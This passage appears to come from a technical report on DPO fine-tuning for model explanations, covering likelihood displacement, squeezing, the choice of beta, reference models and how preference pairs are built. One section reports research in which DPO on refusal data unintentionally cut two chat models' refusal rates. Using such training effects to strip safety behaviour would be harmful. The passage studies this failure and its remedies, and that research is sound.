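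This can only happen if g_l is longer than g_w. A token contributes a small gradient when the model is nearly certain of it, so SFT on the preferred explanations, the usual preparation for DPO, makes g_w shorter. Consistent with this, Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, observed a steeper fall when they ran SFT for longer before DPO. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) also reports that preferred worked solutions to school mathematics problems lost probability under ordinary DPO, especially after SFT on those same solutions. The optimisers used in practice rescale the gradient, so the inequality is only a guide.

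Razin and colleagues demonstrated displacement in a very simple setting. They trained three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to say whether they agreed with a statement, using a single prompt and one-token responses. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs with different prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", probability moved from "Sure" to "Maybe", "No" and "Never". Earlier papers had attributed displacement to large datasets, long responses, small models or the SFT stage. None of these is necessary, because the effect also appeared in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one pair, and in models that had skipped SFT.

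Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make it more likely to say "Yes". A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying two vectors, the token's own (its unembedding) and one that summarises the text so far (the hidden embedding). In a simplified case where each vector has a single component measuring negativity, "Yes" might be −1, "No" 1 and "Never" 2. To raise the score of "No" relative to "Never", training has to lower the hidden embedding. Lowering it by 0.5 reduces the score of "No" by 0.5 and that of "Never" by 1, but raises that of "Yes" by 0.5. The update depends on the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never", so what they have in common cancels out, and the difference can point towards a token with the opposite meaning.

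For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score from the hidden embeddings at every position. If H_w is their sum over the preferred response and H_l their sum over the rejected one, the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

The score has the same form as the condition on the gradients, an overlap minus a squared length, and a higher score predicts a larger fall in the probability of the preferred response. The derivation assumes that training can adjust each hidden embedding freely, which real networks don't allow, so the prediction needed a test. The experimenters took subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, at five levels of the score, and trained models on each subset separately. A higher score always meant a larger fall in the probability of the preferred responses, and on the lowest-scoring pairs that probability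 rose.

Later, *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) took one gradient step on one pair at a time, for 64 prompts, and the preferred response gained probability. Training on many pairs together made their gradients interfere, which the paper suggests as a possible cause of displacement. This is compatible with the result from Razin and colleagues, who chose tokens that a model represents similarly. Ordinary pairs may not overlap enough for the preferred response to lose probability when the model trains on that pair alone. Under Razin and colleagues' theory, other pairs can also make the fall worse.

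### Explanations that share most of their words

If the preferred explanation is "Steel conducts because its electrons move freely" and the rejected one is "Steel conducts because its electrons move slowly", the two are identical up to and including "move". Each shared token has the same context in both explanations, so its gradient appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels exactly. Only the gradients for "freely" and "slowly" remain. This leaves a one-token problem like "No" against "Never", in which "freely" may lose probability to an adverb that appears in neither explanation.

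If the two explanations differ at an early word, the shared words that follow can also lose probability. Suppose "Free electrons carry the current" is preferred and "Heavy electrons carry the current" is rejected, and the policy gives "electrons" a probability of 0.95 after "Free" and 0.80 after "Heavy". The push on the word is proportional to one minus its probability, so the upward push is proportional to 0.05 and the downward push to 0.20. If the network represents the two contexts almost identically, the larger downward push makes "electrons" less likely in both. The preferred explanation then loses probability on a word that was not the reason for the preference.

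*Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) had already pointed to pairs with a small edit distance, where a few changes turn one response into the other. According to Razin and colleagues, *Smaug* showed in controlled settings that such pairs can cause displacement. On UltraFeedback, however, CHES predicted which pairs would cause displacement, and edit distance did not. Shared wording can therefore suggest a risk of displacement but does not reliably measure it. Even when two explanations share few words, the model can represent them similarly because they say the same thing.

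*Unintentional Unalignment* shows what that can lead to in an experiment meant to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and a refusal always counted as better than compliance. The models were already fairly cautious, so both responses were refusals for over 70% of the requests, and a general reward model picked the preferred one. DPO instead lowered the share of training requests that the models refused, from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

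These experiments did not use explanations of a model's answers as training data. But explanations collected in the usual way resemble the refusal data, because a model that explains the same answer five times will often give the same reason in different words.

### Where the probability goes

Ren and Sutherland attribute the lost probability to what they call the squeezing effect, which follows from how a model turns scores into probabilities. A training step that makes one token less likely lowers its score and raises the score of each other token in proportion to that other token's current probability, so the most likely of the others gains most. The table shows the effect of one large step applied directly to the scores of four possible next tokens.

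| Token | Before | After pushing down the fourth token | After pushing down the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| Third | 0.09 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| Fourth | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

The fourth token already had almost no probability, but pushing it down still takes a third of the probability from the second and third tokens and adds it to the first. Pushing down the likely token instead raises all the others. Rejected responses from another model or a human writer tend to be unlikely under the policy, so Ren and Sutherland expect the most squeezing with such data. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same reasoning to explain why DPO often works better on on-policy data.

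Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in six Pythia and Qwen models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on dialogue and general instructions. During DPO they tracked the probability of the preferred and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, and various unrelated texts. Nearly all of these became less likely. They also tracked the sequence made of the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred response. In the run they report in detail, its log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The model was giving more probability to tokens it already favoured, and they suggest this could explain why some models start to repeat phrases after such training.

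Razin and colleagues object that squeezing cannot be the whole explanation. They prove that the preferred response never loses probability in Ren and Sutherland's simplified model, which has one-token responses and a fixed hidden embedding, because the upward push on that response always outweighs the squeeze. In the table's example, if the second token is the preferred one and the step also pushes it up with equal strength, its probability rises from 0.20 to 0.41. Displacement requires the hidden embeddings to move as well. Ren and Sutherland accept that real networks are more complicated than their model and regard the two analyses as consistent.

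Later work has mostly built on the squeezing account. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, traces the problem to "easy" rejected responses, to which the model already assigns low probability. The loss on such a pair is small, but the weight often stays large enough that training keeps pushing the rejected response down. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, where pushing a response down makes errors grow quickly. It treats squeezing and displacement as the same thing, though the proof by Razin and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this.

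### Whether a fall does any harm

Some researchers regard the fall as a normal result of training, and *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument that it is inevitable. If responses are sampled from the reference model, their average log-ratio, log [π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)], is −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model. SFT on the preferred responses trains the reference model to write like them. To the extent that this succeeds, the preferred responses resemble the reference model's own samples, so their average log-ratio has to fall.

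The mathematics is right, but "inevitable" is too strong. In the spoon example, even the best policy has an average log-ratio of 0.2 × 0.705 − 0.8 × 0.295, or −0.095, over the reference model's own explanations, but the log-ratio of A, the preferred explanation, is 0.705. The argument doesn't apply to preferred responses to the extent that they are better than the reference model's usual output, as they are supposed to be. The preferred responses that became more likely on low-CHES pairs are direct evidence that a fall is avoidable.

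Performance can also improve while likelihood falls. *AIPO* (2024) reports that a variant of DPO improved a model's performance while lowering the log-probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses, though the paper then adds a term to counteract the fall. Razin and colleagues infer from DPO's record on general instructions that displacement is often benign there. Quality can rise at first as likelihood falls, and decline later. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) finds signs that the downward push on rejected responses helps DPO generalise better than SFT.

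A fall in the preferred explanation's probability probably matters less when there are many other good explanations. If the aim is to explain conduction correctly, the probability lost by "Electrons move freely in metals" can go to dozens of equally good sentences. Razin and colleagues point out that few responses to a mathematics problem are correct, so almost any displacement does harm, and several earlier papers did find that DPO lowered scores on mathematics and reasoning. Faithful explanations may be closer to the mathematics case. If a model chose "steel" because steel is shiny and heavy, then "steel is shiny and hard" is very similar to the faithful explanation but misdescribes the model's reasons.

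Ren and Sutherland found that paraphrases of the preferred response lost probability faster than the response itself. This counts against the view that the preferred response's lost probability goes to other good wordings. But they tracked only two kinds of paraphrase, both written by ChatGPT, so the probability may have gone to good wordings they didn't track.

### Remedies

The most common remedy adds an SFT term for the preferred response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the combined loss as

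L = L_DPO − α · log π_θ(y_w | x)

where α is a positive coefficient. The two outcomes in the first table no longer tie, because the added term is 39α for the first and 44α for the second. The strength of the upward push on the preferred explanation also changes, from β times the weight to β times the weight plus α. At a margin of 4, β times the weight is about 0.04, so an α of 0.04 doubles the upward push and an α of 1 makes it 26 times as strong, at which point the training is hardly more than SFT. Dividing the added term by the number of tokens makes it less dominant.

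In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, training with this term raised the probability of the preferred solutions and lowered that of the rejected ones. SFT alone raised both almost equally. Accuracy on the school problems rose from 55.6% to 81.6% over several rounds in which the model wrote new solutions and was trained on them, although the new data must account for some of the gain. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to training on explanations, because each response contains reasoning as well as an answer.

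Pal and colleagues put a penalty inside the loss instead:

L = −log σ(β · [margin − λ · max(0, log π_ref(y_w | x) − log π_θ(y_w | x))])

The penalty is zero as long as the preferred explanation is at least as likely as it was under the reference model, and below that level it grows with the shortfall. With λ at 2, the outcome at −39 and −41 keeps its loss of 0.513. The outcome at −44 and −46 has a shortfall of 4, so the bracket becomes 4 − 8 = −4 and the loss rises to 0.913, which is higher than at the start of training. Below the reference level, the penalty multiplies the upward push on the preferred explanation by 1 + λ relative to the downward push on the rejected one, so the preferred explanation falls only if the overlap g_w · g_l exceeds (1 + λ) · ‖g_w‖². Neither this penalty nor the SFT term specifies how the probabilities of explanations outside the pair should change.

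Filtering removes the pairs that cause the problem. A model's hidden embeddings tend to overlap positively with one another, so plain CHES is high whenever the rejected response is the longer one. Razin and colleagues therefore filter with a version that replaces the sums H_w and H_l with averages over tokens. They kept the 5% of their refusal pairs with the lowest scores, and after DPO on these the models refused more often than before training. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but beyond that refusals dropped again. Adding an SFT term also prevented the drop in refusals but raised the refusal rate less. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still cites this comparison in favour of filtering.

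Ren and Sutherland propose running SFT on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones before starting DPO. This makes the rejected responses more likely, so pushing them down causes less squeezing. With ChatGPT as the judge, the resulting model's answers beat those of a normally prepared model 47% of the time before DPO and 69% after four passes of it. With Claude as the judge, the figure after four passes was 60%. For explanations, though, the first stage teaches the model to produce the unfaithful or mistaken ones, which DPO then has to undo.

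Others change the method itself. The 2026 paper on sharpness-aware minimisation uses that technique to look for parameters whose loss stays low when they change slightly. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in the original objective with other measures of distance, chosen so that the resulting loss resists displacement.

Filtering has the best evidence for reducing displacement, but it may suit explanations least. When two explanations differ only in the clause that names the real reason for an answer, that difference is what a trainer who wants faithfulness would like to teach. A filter that removes similar pairs is likely to discard these pairs first. The obvious compromise is to keep them and add a likelihood term, though nobody in these studies tested it on explanations.

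## How beta and the reference model limit the change

DPO limits how far training moves the policy through two things: the coefficient beta and the frozen reference model. Neither is a hard boundary.

### A price and a scale

In the objective behind DPO, β sets how strongly KL divergence from the reference model is penalised. The best policy multiplies each explanation's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the explanation's reward, so halving β has the same effect as doubling every reward. In the spoon example, A has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of 0.2, while B and C have rewards of 0 and reference probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3.

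| β | Best probability of A | KL divergence | Best margin of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.234 | 0.003 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.109 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.649 | 0.474 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 1.607 | 10 |

The readers are the same in every row, and 27 in 100 of them choose B over A. Their mild preference for A barely changes the model when β is 5, but nearly eliminates B and C when β is 0.1.

The loss multiplies the margin by β before converting it into a probability. The policy's implicit estimate of the probability that a reader will choose the preferred explanation is σ(β · margin), which reaches 95% when β · margin is 2.94. The margin must therefore be about 59 at a β of 0.05, 29 at 0.1 and 5.9 at 0.5. At 0.5, the ratio of the preferred explanation's probability to the rejected one's is then 361 times what it was under the reference model. At 0.1, it is about six trillion times as large.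 The factor is so large because the margin adds up changes over every token. If both explanations have 50 tokens, an average change of 0.29 in each token's log-probability is enough to produce it.

The two roles are consistent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 95% preference means a reward difference of 2.94, and the best margin is that difference divided by β.

### Why beta is not a learning rate

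Lowering β and raising the learning rate both tend to move the policy further, but only β changes where the loss is lowest. The learning rate just scales each update. If 73% of labels favour A over B, the loss on those pairs is lowest at a margin of 1/β, whatever the learning rate.

A larger β can speed up training at first. The gradient for a pair is proportional to β · σ(−β · margin). At a margin of zero, this is 0.25 for a β of 0.5 and 0.025 for a β of 0.05, so under plain gradient descent the larger β starts ten times faster. At a margin of 20, it is 0.00002 for the larger β and 0.013 for the smaller, so the run with the larger β has practically stopped learning from that pair. Optimisers that rescale the gradient remove much of the initial difference.

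When all the labels on a pair agree, the loss has no finite minimum, so the policy's end point depends on β, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. A short run with a β of 0.05 may stay closer to the reference model than a long one with a β of 0.5. A trainer therefore can't work out from β alone how far the policy has moved.

### When one explanation always wins

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) argues that the KL penalty stops limiting the policy when preferences are one-sided. Suppose every reader prefers A to B. The Bradley–Terry model can only produce a 100% preference from an infinite reward difference. The best policy depends on that difference divided by β, which is still infinite, so it gives B a probability of zero however large β is.

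Unanimous preferences are common in small datasets. If 80% of readers prefer A, three randomly chosen readers will all choose A about half the time. With one label per pair, the recorded preference is always unanimous. RLHF has the same problem in theory, but Azar and colleagues observe that its reward model usually underfits such labels, so its rewards stay finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

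They trace the problem to what RLHF and DPO reward. Apart from the KL penalty, both maximise the average of log[q/(1 − q)], where q is the probability that a reader prefers the policy's response to another response. Raising q from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31 to this quantity, more than the 2.20 for raising it from 0.5 to 0.9. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises q itself, which cannot exceed 1. For a dataset of pairs, this leads to a squared loss:

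L_IPO = average of (margin − 1/(2β))²

The target margin is 1/(2β), which is 5 at a β of 0.1 and 1 at a β of 0.5. If the margin exceeds the target, training lowers it. When readers disagree about a pair, the minority's labels move the margin towards −1/(2β), so with 73% of labels favouring A it settles at about 0.23/β. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, gives the loss as (β · margin − ½)², which has the same target.

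If the reference model considers two possible responses equally likely and readers always prefer the first, the best policy under DPO writes the first every time at any β. Under IPO, the best policy writes the first with a probability of 0.993 at a β of 0.1, 0.622 at 1 and 0.512 at 10. Azar and colleagues also trained tiny policies with three possible responses for 18,000 steps, ten times per setting. DPO always learned to produce only the response that had beaten the others, while IPO stayed closer to the reference model as β rose.

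The objection is correct about the optimum, but real training runs stop long before they reach it, and Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping can serve as a substitute. They left tests on language models to later work. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, included IPO in a large comparison on chat benchmarks and reported that their adaptive version of DPO outperformed most of the alternatives. Li's comparison of 20 DPO losses on school mathematics also gives little reason to expect much from changing the formula. The theoretical case for IPO is sound, but there is no clear practical case for using it. IPO also doesn't help with single labels of unequal strength, because it sets the same target whether the rejected explanation is slightly vague or plainly false.

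### What the reference model contributes

A model's gap is the log-probability it assigns to the preferred explanation minus the log-probability it assigns to the rejected one. The margin is the policy's gap minus the reference model's gap. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes the reference model as contributing a constant offset to each pair. Training rewards the policy for raising its gap relative to that offset, so the preferred explanation doesn't have to become more likely than the rejected one.

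At the optimum, the policy's gap equals the reference model's gap plus the reward difference divided by β. In the spoon example, the reference model's gap between A and B is log(0.2/0.5), or −0.92. When β is 1, the best policy has a gap of 0.08, so it writes A slightly more often than B. When β is 2, its gap is −0.42, and it writes B 44% of the time and A 29%, although most readers prefer A.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, conclude from cases like this that the two methods optimise different objectives when the reference model is bad enough. This looks wrong, because Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same best policy under the Bradley–Terry model, and the RLHF solution has the same negative gap under Yang and colleagues' formulas. Their observation is still useful because it shows that, under the objective both methods share,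 a poor reference model combined with a strong penalty for change leaves the policy with the reference model's mistakes. Yang and colleagues' remedy adds a constraint that pushes the preferred explanation's probability above the rejected one's.

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, look at the same problem during training. Suppose β is 1, the reference model's gap is −3 and the policy's gap has reached −1. The policy is still 2.7 times as likely to write the rejected explanation, but the margin is already 2 and the pair's weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.119. They call this premature satisfaction. Their method, HyPO, replaces any negative reference gap with zero. The same pair then has a margin of −1 and a weight of 0.731, so training keeps moving the policy towards the preferred explanation. They report an average relative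 improvement of 41.2% over DPO on two chat benchmarks.

The effect depends heavily on β. With a β of 0.1, ordinary DPO would give the example pair a weight of 0.45, meaning the pair is hardly satisfied.

It is also unclear how often a negative gap is a mistake. Yuan and colleagues measured the gaps of three Llama-3-8B models on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset also used in several of the displacement experiments. Even the best aligned of the three gave the rejected response a higher probability in about 45% of pairs. Part of this may be due to length. A thorough explanation can have a lower log-probability than a curt one because it has more tokens, and a method that forces the order to reverse is then partly correcting for length.

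### Why the reference model should resemble the source of the pairs

In the standard recipe, the SFT model generates both responses in each pair and then serves as the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the SFT model as the reference whenever it is available. If it isn't, they run SFT on the preferred responses and use the resulting model instead, which reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the data. They did this for dialogue, where an unknown model had generated the pairs.

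The mismatch matters because log-ratios measure changes relative to the reference model's probabilities. If a physics teacher writes two explanations that have log-probabilities of −200 and −190 under the reference model, DPO can create a margin of 30 between them even though the policy will still practically never produce either. Training then affects the explanations that the policy does produce only as a side effect of shared parameters. The safety experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which DPO worked better after SFT on the preferred responses, fits this account, although such SFT can also worsen likelihood displacement.

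### How small beta can be

The most informative sweep of β is in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024). They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on about 64,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, each starting from an SFT model that also served as its reference. The scores below are from AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses with GPT-4's own, and are corrected for length. Ranking accuracy is the share of validation pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability.

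| β | Mistral score | Mistral ranking accuracy | Tulu 2 score | Tulu 2 ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate output | 68.0% |

The best beta values were 0.01 for Mistral and 0.02 for Tulu 2, well below the usual 0.1. Halving Tulu 2's best value made the model worse than it had been before DPO.

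The accuracy columns show that ranking the preferred response above the rejected one is neither necessary nor sufficient for better output. At a β of 0.1, both policies had improved even though they still ranked most validation pairs the wrong way round. Accuracy kept rising as β fell, right up to the point where Tulu 2 stopped producing usable text.

Liu and colleagues found that part of the reason was extreme changes in the probabilities of a small set of tokens at smaller values of β. A token whose log-probability falls by 10 on average becomes about 22,000 times less likely. The KL penalty applies to the whole response, so it doesn't prevent extreme changes in a few tokens. The token that ends a response was affected most, and outputs generally grew longer as β fell.

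### Stronger, updated and missing reference models

The reference model doesn't have to be the policy's starting point. Liu and colleagues also trained the two models with stronger models as the reference. The table gives the best AlpacaEval 2 score at any β, with each model's own score in brackets.

| Policy | Itself as reference | Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 (20.55) | Llama-3-70B-Instruct (34.40) |
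|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7.57) | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 (8.50) | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

A stronger reference model helped only when it was related to the policy. The Mistral models share a base model, and Tulu 2 descends from Llama 2. Tulu 2 with the Mistral reference produced degenerate text at every β of 0.1 or below. Llama 3 splits text into different tokens from Tulu 2, but this mattered little because the loss uses only the total log-probability of each response.

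In both successful combinations the best β was 1, far higher than with the models' own references. This makes sense because staying close to a better model helps. Even at a β of 10, Mistral scored 18.74 with the stronger Mistral reference. At that β, a reward difference of 1 moves the gap by only 0.1, so the labels can't have contributed much. Most of the gain probably came from imitating the other model's relative probabilities. This is a reason for caution when training explanations, because a policy that imitates a stronger model may explain conduction better, but it is learning how that model would explain an answer rather than what produced its own.

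The trainer can also replace the reference model during training. A method called TR-DPO periodically copies the current policy into the reference model. Every margin then returns to zero and every weight to 0.5, so pairs that had almost stopped contributing start to push again. If each round reaches the optimum for the same rewards, the best policy after k rounds is

π_k(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(k · r(x, y)/β)

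Two rounds at a β of 1 thus end where one round at 0.5 would, with A at 0.649 in the spoon example, and ten rounds bring A to 0.9998. Updating the reference model relaxes the limit in stages. According to Lee and colleagues, the developers of TR-DPO proposed it to reduce overoptimisation. Lee and colleagues object that updates on a fixed schedule can increase KL divergence without improving the model, and that they require more computation.

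Removing the reference model leaves the loss −log σ(β log π_θ(y_w | x) − β log π_θ(y_l | x)). Liu and colleagues show that this corresponds to maximising reward plus β times the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is. A bonus for spreading probability over many responses thus replaces the penalty for departing from the SFT model. With this loss at its best β, 100, Mistral scored 12.84, compared with 16.25 for DPO, and its responses were about twice as long. A third version kept a reference model but gave it only the response, without the prompt, so its probabilities reflected how likely the response was as free-standing text. Mistral scored 13.63 with this version.

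Practical methods without a reference model limit the change in another way. ORPO includes an SFT term for the preferred response, and SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens. Yuan and colleagues say such methods often outperform DPO but are less robust. Some of that advantage may be due to badly tuned baselines. ORPO had outscored Zephyr, a Mistral model trained with DPO at a β of 0.1, but once Liu and colleagues tuned β, DPO scored higher than the 14.7 ORPO reached under comparable conditions. Dropping the reference model saves memory and computation, but this evidence gives no reason to expect better explanations.

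### Setting beta by measurement

The PPO version of RLHF can aim for a chosen KL divergence directly. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) uses a controller that compares the measured divergence with a target after each update. The controller then changes β by at most 4%, raising it if the policy has moved too far and lowering it if the policy has moved too little. Ordinary DPO has no such controller, because it keeps β fixed and doesn't sample from the policy during training.

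A trainer can do the equivalent with a sweep over β. Rafailov and colleagues used β values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 in their film-review experiment, and set PPO's target divergence to 3, 6, 9 or 12. For explanations, the trainer would fine-tune one model at each of several β values, save checkpoints along the way, and use each checkpoint to generate explanations for questions outside the training data. The average log-ratio of these explanations estimates the KL divergence, and a separate test scores their quality. Comparing checkpoints at similar divergences removes much of the confounding from the learning rate.

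The test used to choose β has to measure what the trainer wants. The β that gives the best AlpacaEval score may not be the best for faithfulness, and all the sweeps described here used sentiment, dialogue or general instructions. Validation loss is a poor substitute because it uses the same labels as training and its scale changes with β.

### Different values for different pairs

A single β may suit some pairs better than others. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, trained Pythia models on dialogue pairs in which both responses were fairly close in quality. They then made a second dataset by replacing the rejected responses with weaker ones from an SFT model. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 42% to 33% on the original pairs, but a higher β helped on the second dataset. They attribute the second result to overfitting at low β, since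 a model learns little from pairs that are easy to tell apart and a low β lets it keep adjusting to them. However, the rejected responses in the second dataset also came from a different source, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the difference in quality.

Their method sets β for each batch:

β_batch = [1 + α · (M − M₀)] · β₀

M is the batch's average difference in implicit reward, M₀ is a running average of M, β₀ is the base value, typically 0.1, and α controls how strongly β responds to the gap between M and M₀. With α at 0.5 and β₀ at 0.1, a batch whose M is 1 above the running average gets a β of 0.15, and one whose M is 1 below it gets 0.05. The method also filters out pairs with unusually large or small differences, on the grounds that they are probably uninformative or mislabelled. Wu and colleagues report improvements of more than 10% on Pythia models of three sizes.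 They had tried a separate β for every pair and found it could make training unstable.

Lee and colleagues do set β pair by pair, using a different signal. Their method, ε-DPO, estimates what the policy's gap for each pair would be if training had used a slightly lower or slightly higher β. It approximates both policies from the token scores that DPO has already computed, so it needs no extra training runs. Extrapolating the policy's scores away from the reference model's imitates a lower β, and mixing the two sets of scores imitates a higher one. The pair gets β/(1 + ε) if the gap grows steadily as β falls, β/(1 − ε) if it grows steadily as β rises, and the same β otherwise. The average β across the batch then becomes the base value for the next step.

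With ε at 0.01 and β at 0.1, the two options are 0.099 and 0.101. These small steps may explain why adjusting β for each pair worked here but not for Wu and colleagues, whose formula can change β by half at once. Lee and colleagues report better chat scores than β-DPO or TR-DPO, and a better trade-off between quality and KL divergence than TR-DPO.

Explanations are an awkward case for the rule from Wu and colleagues. When one model writes several explanations of the same answer, they tend to be close in quality, so the rule recommends a low β and therefore large margins. But the explanations also tend to be similar in meaning, which raises the risk of likelihood displacement.

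### Published values

The usual first choice for beta is 0.1. Zephyr and Tulu 2, two influential open models of 2023, both used it, and Wu and colleagues treat it as the default. The sweep by Liu and colleagues suggests that values down to about 0.01 are worth trying when the reference model is the one the policy was initialised from, and values around 1 when it is a stronger related model.

A β chosen for one loss doesn't carry over to another. At IPO's target, β · margin is always 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% preference under the DPO loss. In one experiment, DPO worked best at β = 0.01, while the reference-free loss worked best at β = 100.

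Losses that average log-ratios over tokens cause the most confusion about β. If both explanations have 50 tokens, averaging divides the margin by 50, so a β of 5 permits as much change as 0.1 does in the ordinary loss. With 300 tokens each, the equivalent β is 30. When the lengths differ, no single factor converts one β into the other. Suppose a preferred explanation of 100 tokens has a log-ratio of −10 and a rejected one of 20 tokens has a log-ratio of −4. The ordinary margin is −6, which means the policy has shifted towards the rejected explanation relative to the reference model. The averaged margin is −0.1 − (−0.2), or +0.1, which indicates a shift towards the preferred one.

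OpenAI's fine-tuning platform also offers β as a setting. Customers can choose a number between 0 and 2 or let the platform choose, which is the default. OpenAI's guide to DPO fine-tuning describes higher values as more conservative and lower ones as more aggressive, and it recommends SFT on some of the preferred responses first. OpenAI is now winding the platform down and has closed it to new users. Eligible existing customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, unless the base model shuts down earlier. Fine-tuned models keep running until their base model shuts down, which for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini is 14 January 2027.

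## How pairs of explanations are built

DPO trains on existing preference pairs, so someone must first decide which explanations to compare and which to label as preferred. These decisions deserve care because Ivison and colleagues found that the choice of data changed results far more than the choice between DPO and PPO.

### From a question to a record

A pipeline for post-hoc explanations can have six steps:

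1. Put a question and the model's own answer to it in the prompt.
2. Sample several explanations of that answer.
3. Score each explanation.
4. Choose two and label the higher-scoring one "preferred".
5. Check whether length, style or source predicts the label.
6. Assign whole questions, with all their explanations, to either training or testing.

Both explanations in a pair are for the same answer, so that the label compares the explanations rather than the answers. If one explained "steel" and the other "wood", the label would partly reward the right answer. A trainer who wants faithful explanations should keep the questions that the model got wrong, because an engineer looking for faults most needs the reasons behind wrong answers.

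Besides faithfulness and plausibility, a score can measure utility, which is how much an explanation helps someone achieve a goal. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats the three as complementary. A pair has only one label, so the trainer must pick one quality or decide how to combine several. Readers and judge models can score plausibility. Faithfulness scores come from tests on the model itself, such as corrupting its input.

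Suppose the model writes five explanations for "steel", and ten readers give them these average scores out of 5:

| Explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| A: Electrons move freely in metals. | 4.5 |
| D: Charge flows easily through metals. | 4.3 |
| E: Steel is a metal. | 3.0 |
| B: Steel is shiny and heavy. | 2.0 |
| C: Spoons are usually steel. | 1.0 |

If the trainer chooses A and B, the complete record might look like this:

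| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Question number | 412 |
| Prompt | Which conducts electricity, a wooden spoon or a steel spoon? You answered "steel". Explain why. |
| Preferred | Electrons move freely in metals. |
| Rejected | Steel is shiny and heavy. |
| Scores | 4.5 and 2.0 (plausibility, ten readers) |
| Length | 5 words and 5 words |
| Source | Both from the SFT model, temperature 1 |
| Split | Training |

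DPO uses only the prompt and the two explanations. The other fields let the trainer check the pair. Keeping all five scored explanations makes it easy to choose a different pair later.

Splitting at random by pair could put A over B in the training set and D over C in the test set. A model could then pass the test by remembering what readers preferred in explanations about steel spoons. Reworded copies of a question cause the same problem. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes a filter that finds near-copies by checking for training examples that contain at least half of a test item's eight-token sequences, but it would miss a thorough paraphrase.

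### Choosing two from a ranked set

The simplest rule pairs the best explanation with the worst, here A over C. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of Qwen2 did this with responses sampled from the current policy and scored by a reward model.

Using all pairs gets ten comparisons out of the five explanations. All ten have the same weight when training starts. A wins four comparisons, so it gets the strongest push upwards, and C loses four, so it gets the strongest push downwards. D gets a net push of two upwards and B of two downwards, while the pushes on E cancel. The model therefore learns from the whole ranking, but the ten pairs are based on only five scores, and a mistake in A's score affects four of them. Questions with more samples also produce more pairs, with 28 for eight responses, so they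 count for more unless the trainer corrects for it. *GroupDPO* (2026) proposes a way to train on whole groups with less memory, and includes an all-pairs loss on groups of eight in its tests.

The third rule sets a minimum gap. A minimum of 2 leaves five pairs: A over B, A over C, D over B, D over C and E over C. Chen and colleagues quote the developers of Llama 3, who kept pairs that annotators marked "better" or "significantly better" and discarded pairs of similar responses.

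For explanations, a minimum gap with a cap on the pairs per question seems the safest choice. It lets the trainer pair A with B, which matches it in length, rather than with C, which doesn't. This judgement is based on how the rules select pairs, since none of these works compares them on explanations.

### Scoring errors and confounds

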